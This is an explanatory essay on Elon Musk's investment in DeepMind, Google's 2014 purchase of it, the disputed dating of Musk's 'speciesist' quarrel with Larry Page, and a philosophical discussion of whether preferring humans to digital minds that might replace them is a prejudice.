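# Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind and his argument with Larry Page about AI

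## Why did Musk invest in DeepMind, and how did Google come to own it?

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, invested in the London artificial intelligence company DeepMind around 2012. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, although Musk had tried to stop the sale. Google's chief executive was then its co-founder Larry Page, a friend of Musk's for more than a decade. The two men also quarrelled over whether it would matter if machines one day replaced humanity, and Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Musk has since said that the AI company OpenAI exists because of that remark. Page's side of both the sale and the quarrel is known almost entirely from other people's reports.

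Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis, its chief executive, was a neuroscientist who had designed video games and had once ranked second in the world among chess players under fourteen. The three wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly any intellectual task that a person can do. They also worried about superintelligence, which might follow AGI and would be far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Few investors cared about the field in 2010, after half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain.

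Hassabis therefore sought money from the investor Peter Thiel. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), he spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel funded. He lectured there in August 2010 on how the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, but his real aim was to get a minute with Thiel. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 80 people, Hassabis found a chessboard at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. He knew that Thiel loved chess and had planned to use the game to approach him. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, roughly $2.25 million at the time, becoming DeepMind's first major investors.

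### The lunch at SpaceX

Thiel's fund had also invested in SpaceX, and about two years later Hassabis met Musk at a conference the fund held. Hassabis got a tour of the rocket factory, and afterwards the two had lunch in the canteen.

The two main accounts of the conversation differ on Hassabis's reply. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, writes that Musk told Hassabis a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list, because machines could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to dispose of people. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis agreed that the Mars plan would work, provided superintelligent machines did not follow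 the colonists and destroy humanity there too. Musk, who had not thought of that danger, was speechless.

The small difference between the two versions changes the argument. In Isaacson's, AI is one more disaster from which Mars could be a refuge. In the other, AI makes that refuge useless, because a superintelligence, unlike an asteroid, could chase people there. Only two people took part in the conversation, so both versions presumably come from one or both of them, years later. However, in June 2014, when an interviewer on the business channel CNBC suggested escaping to Mars if AI went wrong, Musk answered that the AI would "chase us there pretty quickly". He had evidently absorbed the point by then, and the similarity between his answer and Hassabis's reported line is some reason to believe the other version over Isaacson's.

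### What Musk bought, and why

Isaacson reports that Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor its work. Musk explained his reasons in the same CNBC interview, which Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, dates to 17 June. He said he was not looking for a return on his investments in DeepMind and a second AI start-up, Vicarious: "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on." He spoke of a potentially dangerous outcome and mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network turns on humanity. When the interviewer asked which dangers he could do something about, he said he did not know.

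Fortune (2017) gave the same motive three years later but used the same quotation, so it is not independent evidence. Musk made the original statement five months after Google bought DeepMind, when he had already fought over the company and lost. Still, the explanation fits what he did. Metz and colleagues write that he had an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, and that he broke it for DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He also tried to block the sale to Google even though it made him a quick profit, which suggests that he had not invested for that reason.

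It is less clear how owning shares in DeepMind was supposed to keep anyone safe. An investor may hear things that outsiders do not, but unless he owns a large part of the company, he cannot tell the researchers what to build or the founders whom to sell to.

Musk probably did not own much of DeepMind, although his percentage remains unknown. British companies must file an annual return that lists their shareholders. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports an analysis of DeepMind's return at the time of the sale. Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares (27.4 per cent), and Hassabis held 3,435,605 (20.9 per cent). Everyone else, including the other two founders, shared the remaining 52 per cent or so. Musk's shares may not have been in his own name, since City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*, written when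 the news broke, describes the investor as "a trust led by" Musk. The newspaper called the trust a small investor, but it said the same of Founders Fund, which owned more than a quarter of the company, so the description is weak evidence of the size of Musk's stake.

Metz and colleagues say that Musk made money on the sale, which sets a rough lower limit on his stake in DeepMind. If he invested $5 million and Google's money went to shareholders in proportion to their shares, he must have owned more than 1.25 per cent of the company at a price of $400 million, or more than about 0.8 per cent at $650 million. (Reports of the sale give both prices.) These percentages are only minimums, and they depend on Isaacson's figure of $5 million.

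### How Google came to buy

Musk may have helped bring about the sale that he then tried to stop. According to Isaacson, he described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after the lunch with Hassabis. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his history of the company, that Musk bragged to Page about his investment, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer thinks this was possibly important in prompting Google to buy DeepMind. That caution seems right, since Page had other ways to hear of the company, and Metz and colleagues attribute his interest to something he saw for himself.

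That was a demonstration of a program playing Atari video games such as *Space Invaders*, *Pong* and *Breakout*. Nobody had programmed the rules into it. It received the raw pixels on the screen and learned by trial and error which moves raised the score, a method that researchers call reinforcement learning. It played badly at first, but it eventually played some of the games better than people can. This interested a company that wanted to build a general intelligence because one program had learned several different games without any change to its code.

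Meanwhile the price of AI researchers was rising fast. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published striking results in image recognition and then put themselves up for auction. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out. Microsoft dropped out, returned at $37 million, and dropped out again. Google won with a bid of $44 million for the three researchers. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. After the auction, according to Metz and colleagues, he decided he had no choice but to sell.

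Hassabis was also short of money. Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because investing in it was contrarian. By late 2012, in Mallaby's account, Thiel had stopped investing more on the grounds that the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AI in 2012, with some reason. Hassabis disliked the time and effort that fundraising took from research.

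Three people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. Musk had already told Page about the company when Page approached its founder, Hassabis, about it in June 2013, at a birthday party Musk hosted in Tarrytown, New York. Isaacson instead places Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, California, and this discrepancy also affects the dating of the quarrel between Musk and Page.

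According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered DeepMind's founders a bigger payout than Google did, but they turned him down because he would not accept two conditions. Nobody was to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists was to oversee any AGI that the company built. Google accepted both. Mallaby, as cited in the review, gives a different reason. After talking with Zuckerberg, Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who thought AI no more important than 3D printing would have seen little point in an oversight board for it.

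Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected DeepMind's code before the purchase went through. The technology news site Re/code broke the story on 26 January 2014, and Google then confirmed it. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes a passage in which Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a way to acquire talent and said that Page had led it himself. This is about the closest the record comes to describing Page's own role, and the sources are unnamed.

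On the reviewer's reading of Mallaby's history, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The reviewer sees Hassabis as torn between two ambitions, to be a great scientist and to steer humanity through its encounter with machine intelligence, and thinks the sale served the first. Hassabis gave up a good deal of control in exchange for no longer having to look for money, though he tried to keep some control through the two conditions.

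### The price

Google confirmed the purchase but declined to say what it had paid, which is the main reason published figures range from about $400 million to $650 million. Re/code reported $400 million and City A.M. reported £400 million. Nearly ten years later, Metz and colleagues wrote that Google offered $650 million.

Two of these three figures are roughly equal, since a pound was worth about $1.65 in January 2014, making £400 million roughly $660 million. The disagreement is between Re/code's $400 million and a group of estimates around one and a half times as high. Someone may have put the wrong currency sign in front of "400 million", as the matching digits suggest, but nothing on record confirms this. The totals might also differ because some sources counted later payments to staff and others did not.

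Pulse Nigeria's article gives another pair of figures, around $600 million or £463 million. The pound figure is the dollar figure converted at a later exchange rate, not an independent estimate, because it implies about $1.30 to the pound, far below the rate in early 2014. On balance, the higher range is more likely, because the British report from the week of the sale and the later New York Times investigation agree on it.

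### The attempt to stop the sale

Musk learned of Google's plan late in 2013 and was dismayed. He and his friend Luke Nosek, who had co-founded Founders Fund with Thiel, tried to raise money for an alternative. According to Isaacson, the two men went to an upstairs closet during a party in Los Angeles and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk pleaded that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

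It is doubtful that this was a formal counter-bid. Isaacson describes only an effort to raise financing. Mallaby writes that Musk "tried to buy DeepMind" in early 2014 and that DeepMind spurned his "bid", but, as the reviewer complains, he says little about why Hassabis turned it down. The dates are compatible, since the effort could have begun in December and failed in January. But no price, list of backers or written offer from Musk has surfaced, so for now it is safer to call this an attempt to raise money than a rival offer that DeepMind's shareholders could have accepted.

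Hassabis was understandably unmoved. Musk and Nosek had to find several hundred million dollars within weeks, then keep paying for computers and salaries for years. Their obvious partner was Thiel, whose fund was already the largest known shareholder, but he had lost interest in investing more. Google already had the money and the computers. The reviewer points out that staying independent was possible in principle, since the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money that way. But Hassabis could not have known that in January 2014, and he would have been staking DeepMind on a plan that Musk and Nosek were proposing to him from a closet. It remains unsettled whether DeepMind would have been freer under their plan or under Google, and the reviewer finds that the sources give conflicting impressions.

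Musk's motive is also disputed. In public he has often objected to any big corporation controlling AI, but when he spoke to Hassabis he named only one man. Mallaby doubts the high-minded explanation. He writes that Musk wanted DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity", and that a year later Musk was still so bitter that, if he could not build AI himself, he wanted nobody to. By then Musk was calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. Mallaby's reading is hostile and stretches the facts a little, because someone who honestly feared a dangerous technology might also want to keep it out of one person's hands. But Musk's fear of AI and his wish to be in charge of it both gave him reason to want DeepMind in 2014, so his conduct during the sale does not show which one drove him.

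### The safety board

After the sale, Musk was no longer a shareholder. His only remaining formal connection to DeepMind was a seat on the oversight board that its founders had demanded, which sources call either the ethics board or the safety council. According to the review of Mallaby's book, Suleyman had pressed harder for the board than any other leader at DeepMind. Isaacson writes that Page initially agreed to it with Musk as a member.

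The board first met on 14 August 2015, almost nineteen months after Google announced the purchase. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, report that it took place in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Hassabis, Page and Google's chair, Eric Schmidt, attended, along with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others. The founders had asked for an independent board, but Google's head and chair were both at the meeting, as was Musk, a former DeepMind shareholder who had tried to prevent the purchase.

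Musk thought the board was, in Isaacson's paraphrase, basically bullshit. Isaacson says Musk therefore began to hold dinners about how to counter Google, and that he took his worries to President Obama in May 2015. That order of events cannot be right if the board met in August, as Metz and colleagues date it. Musk may well have despised the board, but he was lobbying against the danger at least three months before it met.

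Mallaby writes that Hassabis, for his part, felt double-crossed by both Musk and Hoffman. DeepMind had shared its plans with the board members in good faith, and he believed the two men had used what they heard. Before the year was over, Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a competitor. Whoever was more to blame, DeepMind could not have kept sharing its research plans for long with a board whose members were setting up a rival laboratory.

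According to Isaacson, the board's meeting at SpaceX was its first and only one. Google and DeepMind declined to tell the press who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether it did anything. In October 2017 DeepMind started a research team on the ethics of AI, but the team was internal and had no power over Google. DeepMind's executives spent years trying to win more autonomy from Google. That effort ended in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

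## What did Musk and Page say to each other, and when?

Musk and Page had been arguing about AI for about a year when Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control its future. Their famous argument, in which Page called Musk a speciesist, very probably happened after Google bought DeepMind, at a party in July 2015. Musk's biographer dates it two years earlier, and Musk's own accounts vary. Everyone who tells the story agrees that Page was less worried than Musk and used the word "speciesist", but they disagree about the year and the place. Only Musk has said that Page would not have minded if humanity died out.

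### The party in Napa Valley

The best account comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was a guest and heard the argument. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He described the evening in the first chapter of his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and no other account is nearly as early. He dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party in Napa Valley that Musk gave with his then wife, Talulah Riley.

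Tegmark recalls that he and Page had dinner with their wives that evening and discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page thought was a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk began debating the future of AI. The debate went on into the early hours, and a growing circle of guests listened and joined in.

Page defended what Tegmark calls digital utopianism, the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that it will almost certainly turn out well if people leave digital minds free and do not try to stop or enslave them. Page thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. His main worries were that alarm about AI might delay this or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept pressing him for details, such as why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything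 people care about. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of being a "speciesist", which he explains as someone who treats some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon and not carbon.

Metz and colleagues published their version in December 2023, more than eight years after the party, and interviewed two of the guests. They too put the quarrel beside a swimming pool in Napa Valley in July 2015, during a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday. The date fits, since he turned 44 at the end of June. After dinner on the first night, he and Page sat down near a fire pit, and some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to listen. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. In this version,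 Page uses the word only once, at the end, in frustration, and Musk later called it "the last straw". Many of the guests seemed stunned but amused, and went to bed thinking they had heard another of Silicon Valley's esoteric party debates.

The two accounts are probably not independent. Metz and colleagues spell the insult "specieist", an unusual spelling that Tegmark also uses, and they also describe Page's vision as a "digital utopia". They had presumably read *Life 3.0*, and Tegmark may even have been one of their two guests. However, Tegmark's account of the evening doesn't mention the fire pit, the merging with machines or the competition for resources, so the reporters must also have had information that was not in that account.

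The exact words in either version deserve little weight, because the guests heard the argument outdoors, late at night and after drinks, and Page's side was hard to hear. He has had a vocal cord ailment for many years and, according to Metz and colleagues, described his vision in a whisper.

### Why 2013 is probably wrong

Isaacson tells a very similar story about Musk's birthday party in 2013, also in Napa Valley. In his version, Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that should not go out. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense and saw no reason why a machine's consciousness, if it could have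 one, would be less valuable. He called Musk a "specist", and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", adding with an expletive that he liked humanity.

Isaacson does not claim to have been there and names no witness. His source was most likely Musk, who gave him long access for the biography and used the phrase "pro-human" again when he told the story in court in 2026. If so, Musk's good lines in this version are his own account of what he said, given about ten years later. They may be accurate, but people tend to improve their own side of an argument when they retell it.

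The date is the weakest part of Isaacson's account. Mallaby places Musk's party in the year Isaacson gives in Tarrytown, New York, though Mallaby could be mistaken, or Musk could have celebrated twice. Isaacson's scene matches the 2015 party in nearly everything except the year: a birthday, Napa Valley, a heated debate about machines replacing people, and the same unusual insult. Isaacson or his source more likely got the year wrong than the two men had the same fight at two birthday parties in Napa Valley. Tegmark also gives an exact day and wrote within two years of it.

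The date matters because Isaacson uses the quarrel to explain what Musk did next, writing that Musk was "therefore" dismayed by Google's plan to buy DeepMind. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, follows Isaacson and writes that Musk approached Hassabis shortly after the quarrel. But if the quarrel took place in July 2015, Google had already owned DeepMind for almost eighteen months, so the quarrel cannot have been the reason Musk tried to stop the sale.

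### The talks at Page's house

Musk could have distrusted Page in 2013 because of their conversations at Page's house in Palo Alto, without any quarrel at a party. Musk often stayed there, and Page himself confirmed the visits, joking in a remark Thier quotes that Musk was "kind of homeless" and would email to ask whether he could come over. According to Isaacson, Hassabis alerted Musk to the dangers of AI in 2012, and Musk then brought them up with Page almost obsessively, late at night. Page was dismissive. Musk also told the television host Tucker Carlson about these conversations in April 2023.

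Page made that joke to an earlier biographer, Ashlee Vance. Vance's *Elon Musk* is useful here because it came out in May 2015, two months before the Napa party, so nothing in it can be a memory of that night. Vance describes a dinner at which Musk said he was really worried that Page might be building a fleet of intelligent robots capable of destroying mankind. Musk called Page a close friend and fundamentally well-intentioned, but thought he was too nice and so assumed that machines would always do what people wanted. "He could produce something evil by accident," Musk said.

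Vance gives no date for the dinner, but it took place eighteen months after he told Musk about the book, and he had only begun to look closely at Musk in 2012, so it is very unlikely to have been before the middle of 2013. Musk told him that Page assumed machines would always obey us. In Isaacson's account, Page had asked, at about the same time or earlier, why it would matter if machines surpassed us. These views differ, because if machines always obey, the question of whether they may replace people does not come up. Musk may have been protecting a friend, since he did not yet know whether he could trust Vance. Still, he was complaining about this very subject, and if Page had already called him a speciesist, he would probably have mentioned it. This is another reason to doubt the 2013 date for the argument, though not a conclusive one.

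Page may have used the word on several occasions. Tegmark heard it more than once in a single night, and people tend to repeat a favourite term for an opponent's mistake. Musk's accounts do not settle the matter. Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* reports that he told Carlson about the long discussions in Palo Alto and then about the insult, which he said others had witnessed. Witnesses seem more likely at a party than at a private house late at night.

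Musk told the story again on 28 April 2026 as the first witness in *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning its founding non-profit mission. A reporter for The Ringer (2026), who was in the courtroom, understood the scene to be set at Page's home, but found Musk's telling so sudden and muddled that she doubted she could have followed it without already knowing the story. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, writes instead that Musk testified about a meeting in 2015. This may not be independent confirmation of the year, because Roytburg also defines the insult in almost exactly the words that Metz and colleagues had used, and the date may come from their article rather than Musk's testimony.

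The most likely explanation is that Musk has combined several years of private talks with one public quarrel, as people easily do with a story they tell often. That would account for the different settings without anyone having lied. If so, a remark he now places in the same conversation as the insult could come from one of the private talks, which nobody else heard.

### What Page said about human extinction

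Under oath, Musk attributed a much harsher remark to Page than anyone had reported before. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes him as saying Page answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said he called that insane, and Page then called him a speciesist. The Ringer words the testimony slightly differently, but the meaning is the same, so there is little doubt about what Musk said in court.

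Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told story", and TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that he had never before told it under oath. The insult was already known, but the answer about extinction seems to have been new. In 2023 Musk described a much milder exchange to Carlson, in which Page called him a speciesist when he asked about making sure that humanity would be all right. He also hedged, saying that it was at least his "perception" that Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. A month later he told CNBC that Page had been "quite cavalier" about the danger. Neither description implies that Page would have accepted the end of humanity.

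Other people's retellings have also made the story more extreme. Musk told Carlson that Page wanted a digital superintelligence, "basically a digital god", as soon as possible. Thier inserts a bracketed word that makes Page seem to hope to become a digital god himself.

No other account includes the remark about extinction, although two come close. In Isaacson's, Musk warns that machines might make humans extinct, and Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. But machines could surpass humans without wiping them out. Page also attaches the condition that consciousness could exist in a machine, whereas in the courtroom version AI only has to survive. In the account by Metz and colleagues, Page expects the best intelligence to win a competition for resources, which humans might well lose. He does not say he would be content with that, and he also expects humans to merge with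 the machines, so he may not have thought of the two as separate competitors.

Tegmark's silence on the point is stronger evidence, because he heard Musk ask a very similar question. Musk asked why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about, which only makes sense if Page had been claiming that it would not. Tegmark was writing a book to persuade readers to take the risks of AI seriously, and in January 2015 Musk had pledged to fund his institute's research programme. He therefore had good reason to print it if Page had said in front of him that human extinction would be fine. Instead, he describes Page as expecting things to go well.

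This argument has limits. Tegmark clearly liked Page, whom he calls thoughtful and soft-spoken, and he compresses a debate of several hours into about a paragraph. He also doesn't say whether the good outcome Page expected included humans. Someone who regards digital life as the next step in evolution might think the universe would go on very well without us. Page could even have said both things. He might have believed that AI would almost certainly turn out well for people and, when Musk pressed him on the worst case, answered that something of value would survive even then. That answer would not mean he wanted the worst case or was indifferent to it.

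Page probably said something that Musk took as indifference to human extinction, but the exact words come only from Musk's memory. Being under oath gave Musk a reason to be careful, but it didn't improve his memory of a conversation from more than ten years earlier. He was also seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and it helped his case if OpenAI had been founded in response to a reckless Google.

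### Page's side

Page does not appear to have answered any of this in public. Neither Metz and colleagues nor Roytburg quotes a reply from him, and no statement from Google on his behalf is known. It would be unfair to read his silence as an admission, since he was not a defendant in the trial and a denial would only have drawn more attention to the story.

Page once spoke publicly about the survival of humanity, in an interview at a TED conference in 2014. Thier recalls that Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. "He wants to go to Mars, to back up humanity," Page said, calling that a worthy goal. He was praising a friend's rocket company, not discussing AI, so we can't tell from the remark what he would have said about a future without humans. But it is hard to see why anyone would want to back up humanity if losing it would be fine. The remark also shows that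 Page was still on warm terms with Musk after the fight over DeepMind.

Even the 2015 quarrel may not have ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, though both attended the meeting of DeepMind's safety board four weeks later. Musk gives a different cause. He testified that Page refused ever to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers, to OpenAI. He had already told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" by this. Musk's account would put the break some months after the party. Fortune, apparently unaware of it, still included the pair in a 2016 list of business leaders who were surprisingly close friends.

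## Is it a prejudice to prefer humans to digital minds?

In Isaacson's account, when Page called Musk a speciesist, Musk more or less accepted the charge and said he was pro-human. He did not need to concede that much. Someone who gives machines and humans equal moral weight can still object to machines killing everyone, so Musk's main worry did not depend on preferring his own species. The charge of speciesism better fits another remark Musk reportedly made, that human consciousness in particular is precious.

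### From animals to machines

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, in a pamphlet against experiments on animals. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word with his book *Animal Liberation* (1975). Its first chapter, *All Animals Are Equal*, begins with equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength and even their capacity for pain, so the demand for equality cannot rest on their being alike. Singer treats equality as a rule about how to act, which is to give the same weight to the similar interests of everyone an action affects. The rule forbids discounting a pig's interests because it is a pig, but it doesn't require treating pigs and children the same. Children in America need to learn to read, whereas pigs may need only other pigs, enough food and room to run.

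Singer quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people, and asks why higher intelligence should entitle humans to exploit animals. This is a problem for Page because, if intelligence gives no right over the less intelligent, a superintelligence has no more right to get rid of humans than humans have to mistreat pigs. Page's reported forecast that the best intelligence would win may be correct, but someone who shares Singer's view could not welcome that result just because the winners were more intelligent.

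Page used the word to defend digital minds, which, unlike the animals that Singer defends, did not exist in 2015. Few people doubt that pigs can suffer, but philosophers disagreed about whether a machine could feel anything. Going by Tegmark's explanation of the insult, Page was objecting to ranking a being lower because it is made of silicon. That complaint is more about substrate, the physical material that a mind runs on, than about species. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001) gave this fault the more exact name "carbon-chauvinism" and thought it objectionable on the same grounds as racism.

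### What Page was claiming

Page's argument, as Tegmark reports it, contains at least four claims: that a mind's worth does not depend on what it is made of, that machines could have minds worth as much as ours, that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that digital minds will almost certainly produce a good outcome if people leave them free. A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest.

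The claim about substrate is the hardest to deny. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience also have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They argue that substrate matters no more in itself than skin colour does. However, they point out that this principle does not imply that a computer could be conscious. It also leaves open the moral status of a superintelligence, which by definition would not function like a human.

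Bostrom and Yudkowsky use two common criteria to judge whether a machine could matter as much as a person. Sentience is the capacity for experiences such as pain. Sapience is a set of higher abilities, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. A sentient machine without language would be like a mouse, which people may not hurt without a strong reason. A machine that also had the sapience of a normal adult, if it could be built, would have full moral status.

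Page may well be right that only digital life can cross the galaxy, since human bodies are badly suited to journeys of thousands of years. But digital minds could leave while humans stayed on Earth, so this gives humans no reason to make way for them.

Page's confidence in a good outcome is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be wrong even if he was right about substrate. A murderer has the same basic moral status as anyone else, but nobody concludes from this that people will almost certainly behave well if left alone. Musk's better reply was to ask why Page was so confident, and Page did not answer that question by calling him a speciesist.

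One possible answer comes from philosophers in the Kantian tradition, who have argued that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the argument that superintelligence is dangerous assumes instead that a superintelligence need not be benevolent. Nobody reports Page making the Kantian argument, though it would explain his confidence. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, takes the view more common among people who worry about AI, that being extremely good at achieving ends does not imply having good ones. Philosophers have not settled the matter, but the uncertainty favours Musk, because he needed only a reasonable doubt about the good outcome that Page thought almost certain.

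Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whom Tegmark counts among the digital utopians, has explained his own version at more length. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued that no authority or consensus can steer the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Even if every step is correct, it doesn't follow that those beings ought to hold power. Sutton seems to recognise this, as he also told Patel that both good and bad outcomes are possible and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is much more cautious than the view Tegmark attributes to Page, and voluntary change would rule out the disaster Musk was worried about.

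### When everyone counts equally

Suppose that eight billion humans share the Earth with eight billion conscious machines, each with the same moral worth as a person. The machines kill all the humans to take their land and electricity. This is wrong because it takes the victims' lives without their consent, and people would condemn half of humanity for the same reason if it killed the other half for its land. Reversing the roles is a simple check for bias. Someone who would object just as strongly to humans killing eight billion such machines is not a speciesist, and can still want safeguards against the machines.

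Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls it the "consensus view" that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Torres says that even most people who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed accept this. If Page made the remark about extinction that Musk attributed to him in court, he was rejecting a view that almost everyone holds.

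A total utilitarian can agree that the killing harms its victims and still favour the machines. On this theory, the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives. Deaths count against an outcome, but a large enough gain outweighs them. If the resources eight billion people use could support a trillion digital minds, each as happy as a person, replacing the people would multiply total welfare by 125.

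The real numbers could be far larger. Torres cites estimates that the Milky Way could hold 10^45 digital people per century. Writers usually cite such figures to show how much future welfare extinction would destroy. But if the machines that killed us went on to create those digital people, most of that welfare would still exist, and the same arithmetic would support letting them replace us. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for slowing AI down sounds utilitarian but rests on non-utilitarian assumptions, unless one argues, for example, that the AIs would lack morally valuable consciousness or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering.

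This is a serious argument, but it does not support Page's accusation, because it does not depend on the new minds being digital. By the same reasoning, it would be right to kill eight billion people to make room for a trillion smaller, happier humans. Anyone who would condemn that too is rejecting total utilitarianism for reasons unrelated to species.

Another objection is that humans already exist and would lose their lives, whereas a digital mind that nobody creates loses nothing. Bostrom relies on a similar distinction between actual and potential beings. Right after saying that substrate doesn't matter, he writes that we ought not to create new beings that we expect to harm the interests of existing persons. He therefore condemns carbon-chauvinism but also opposes building the kind of AI Musk feared. Taken to its limit, though, putting existing people first implies that nothing bad would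 happen if everyone freely chose not to have children and humanity died out. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

*Eigenism* (2026) offers a different answer: wellbeing carries moral weight when it is connected to the lives around it. Billions of interchangeable AI agents with no ties to anyone would then add little. This undercuts the case for replacing humans with them, but it looks too convenient, since it would also seem to discount a hermit or an isolated tribe.

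Even a total utilitarian should compare replacement with coexistence rather than with a world that has no digital minds. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars and humans need only one, so leaving them the Earth would still leave digital minds almost all of the galaxy. A strict total utilitarian would still want that last star, but the gain would be tiny compared with the risk of making an irreversible mistake.

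### Whether the successors would feel anything

Page was right to call the question of whether machines must be conscious a red herring as far as danger goes, since a machine that feels nothing can still kill people. But consciousness matters a great deal to whether humanity's successors could make up for its loss. On many views, a being that experiences nothing has no welfare, so even a trillion unconscious machines would have none.

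Page may have meant something narrower. In Isaacson's version, he asks why a machine's consciousness should be worth less, which makes the machine's value depend on its being conscious. He may have thought it enough that some machines could be conscious. But to be almost certain of a good outcome, he would have needed reason to think that the machines that took over would be conscious.

A total utilitarian who maximises expected welfare might replace humans with digital minds despite doubting that those minds are conscious. Replacing eight billion people with a trillion digital minds would raise expected welfare whenever the chance that they are conscious is above 0.8 per cent. Many people will see this as a reason to distrust the method. Even by the utilitarian's own standard, it would usually be better to keep the humans alive and first find out whether the digital minds are conscious.

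Musk's reply that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light also depends on whether our digital successors would be conscious. If they weren't, consciousness would end with us, and we could regret that without being biased towards humans. Page's question was fair if they would be conscious, since consciousness would then continue after us.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

The charge of prejudice does fit one case, in which people freely stop having children and conscious, happy machines inherit the Earth. Nobody kills anyone, and consciousness goes on. A person who would still be sorry about this outcome probably prefers humans simply because they are human. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that ideas about AI succeeding humanity are gaining momentum. It describes some of their supporters as explicitly opposed to human torment and destruction, yet open to digital species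 replacing us.

The best-known defence of preferring humans is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice*, an essay written mainly against Singer's views on animals. Williams argues that the preference need only express that humans are more important *to us*. It need not imply, as critics suppose, that humans matter more in the scheme of things, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything matters. He also denies that the preference works like racism. Racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about other people's intellectual or moral weakness, whereas people who hear that there are human beings in a burning building try to rescue them simply because they are human.

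If Williams is right, the cosmic part of digital utopianism has a serious problem. Sutton invited Patel to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe", from which the arrival of designed minds is one of four great stages. Page appealed to cosmic evolution in a similar way. On Williams's view, the universe has no point of view to take, and the one they describe belongs only to particular humans who find the prospect exciting. The same objection applies to Musk's flicker of light if he meant that it was precious to the universe and not just to people.

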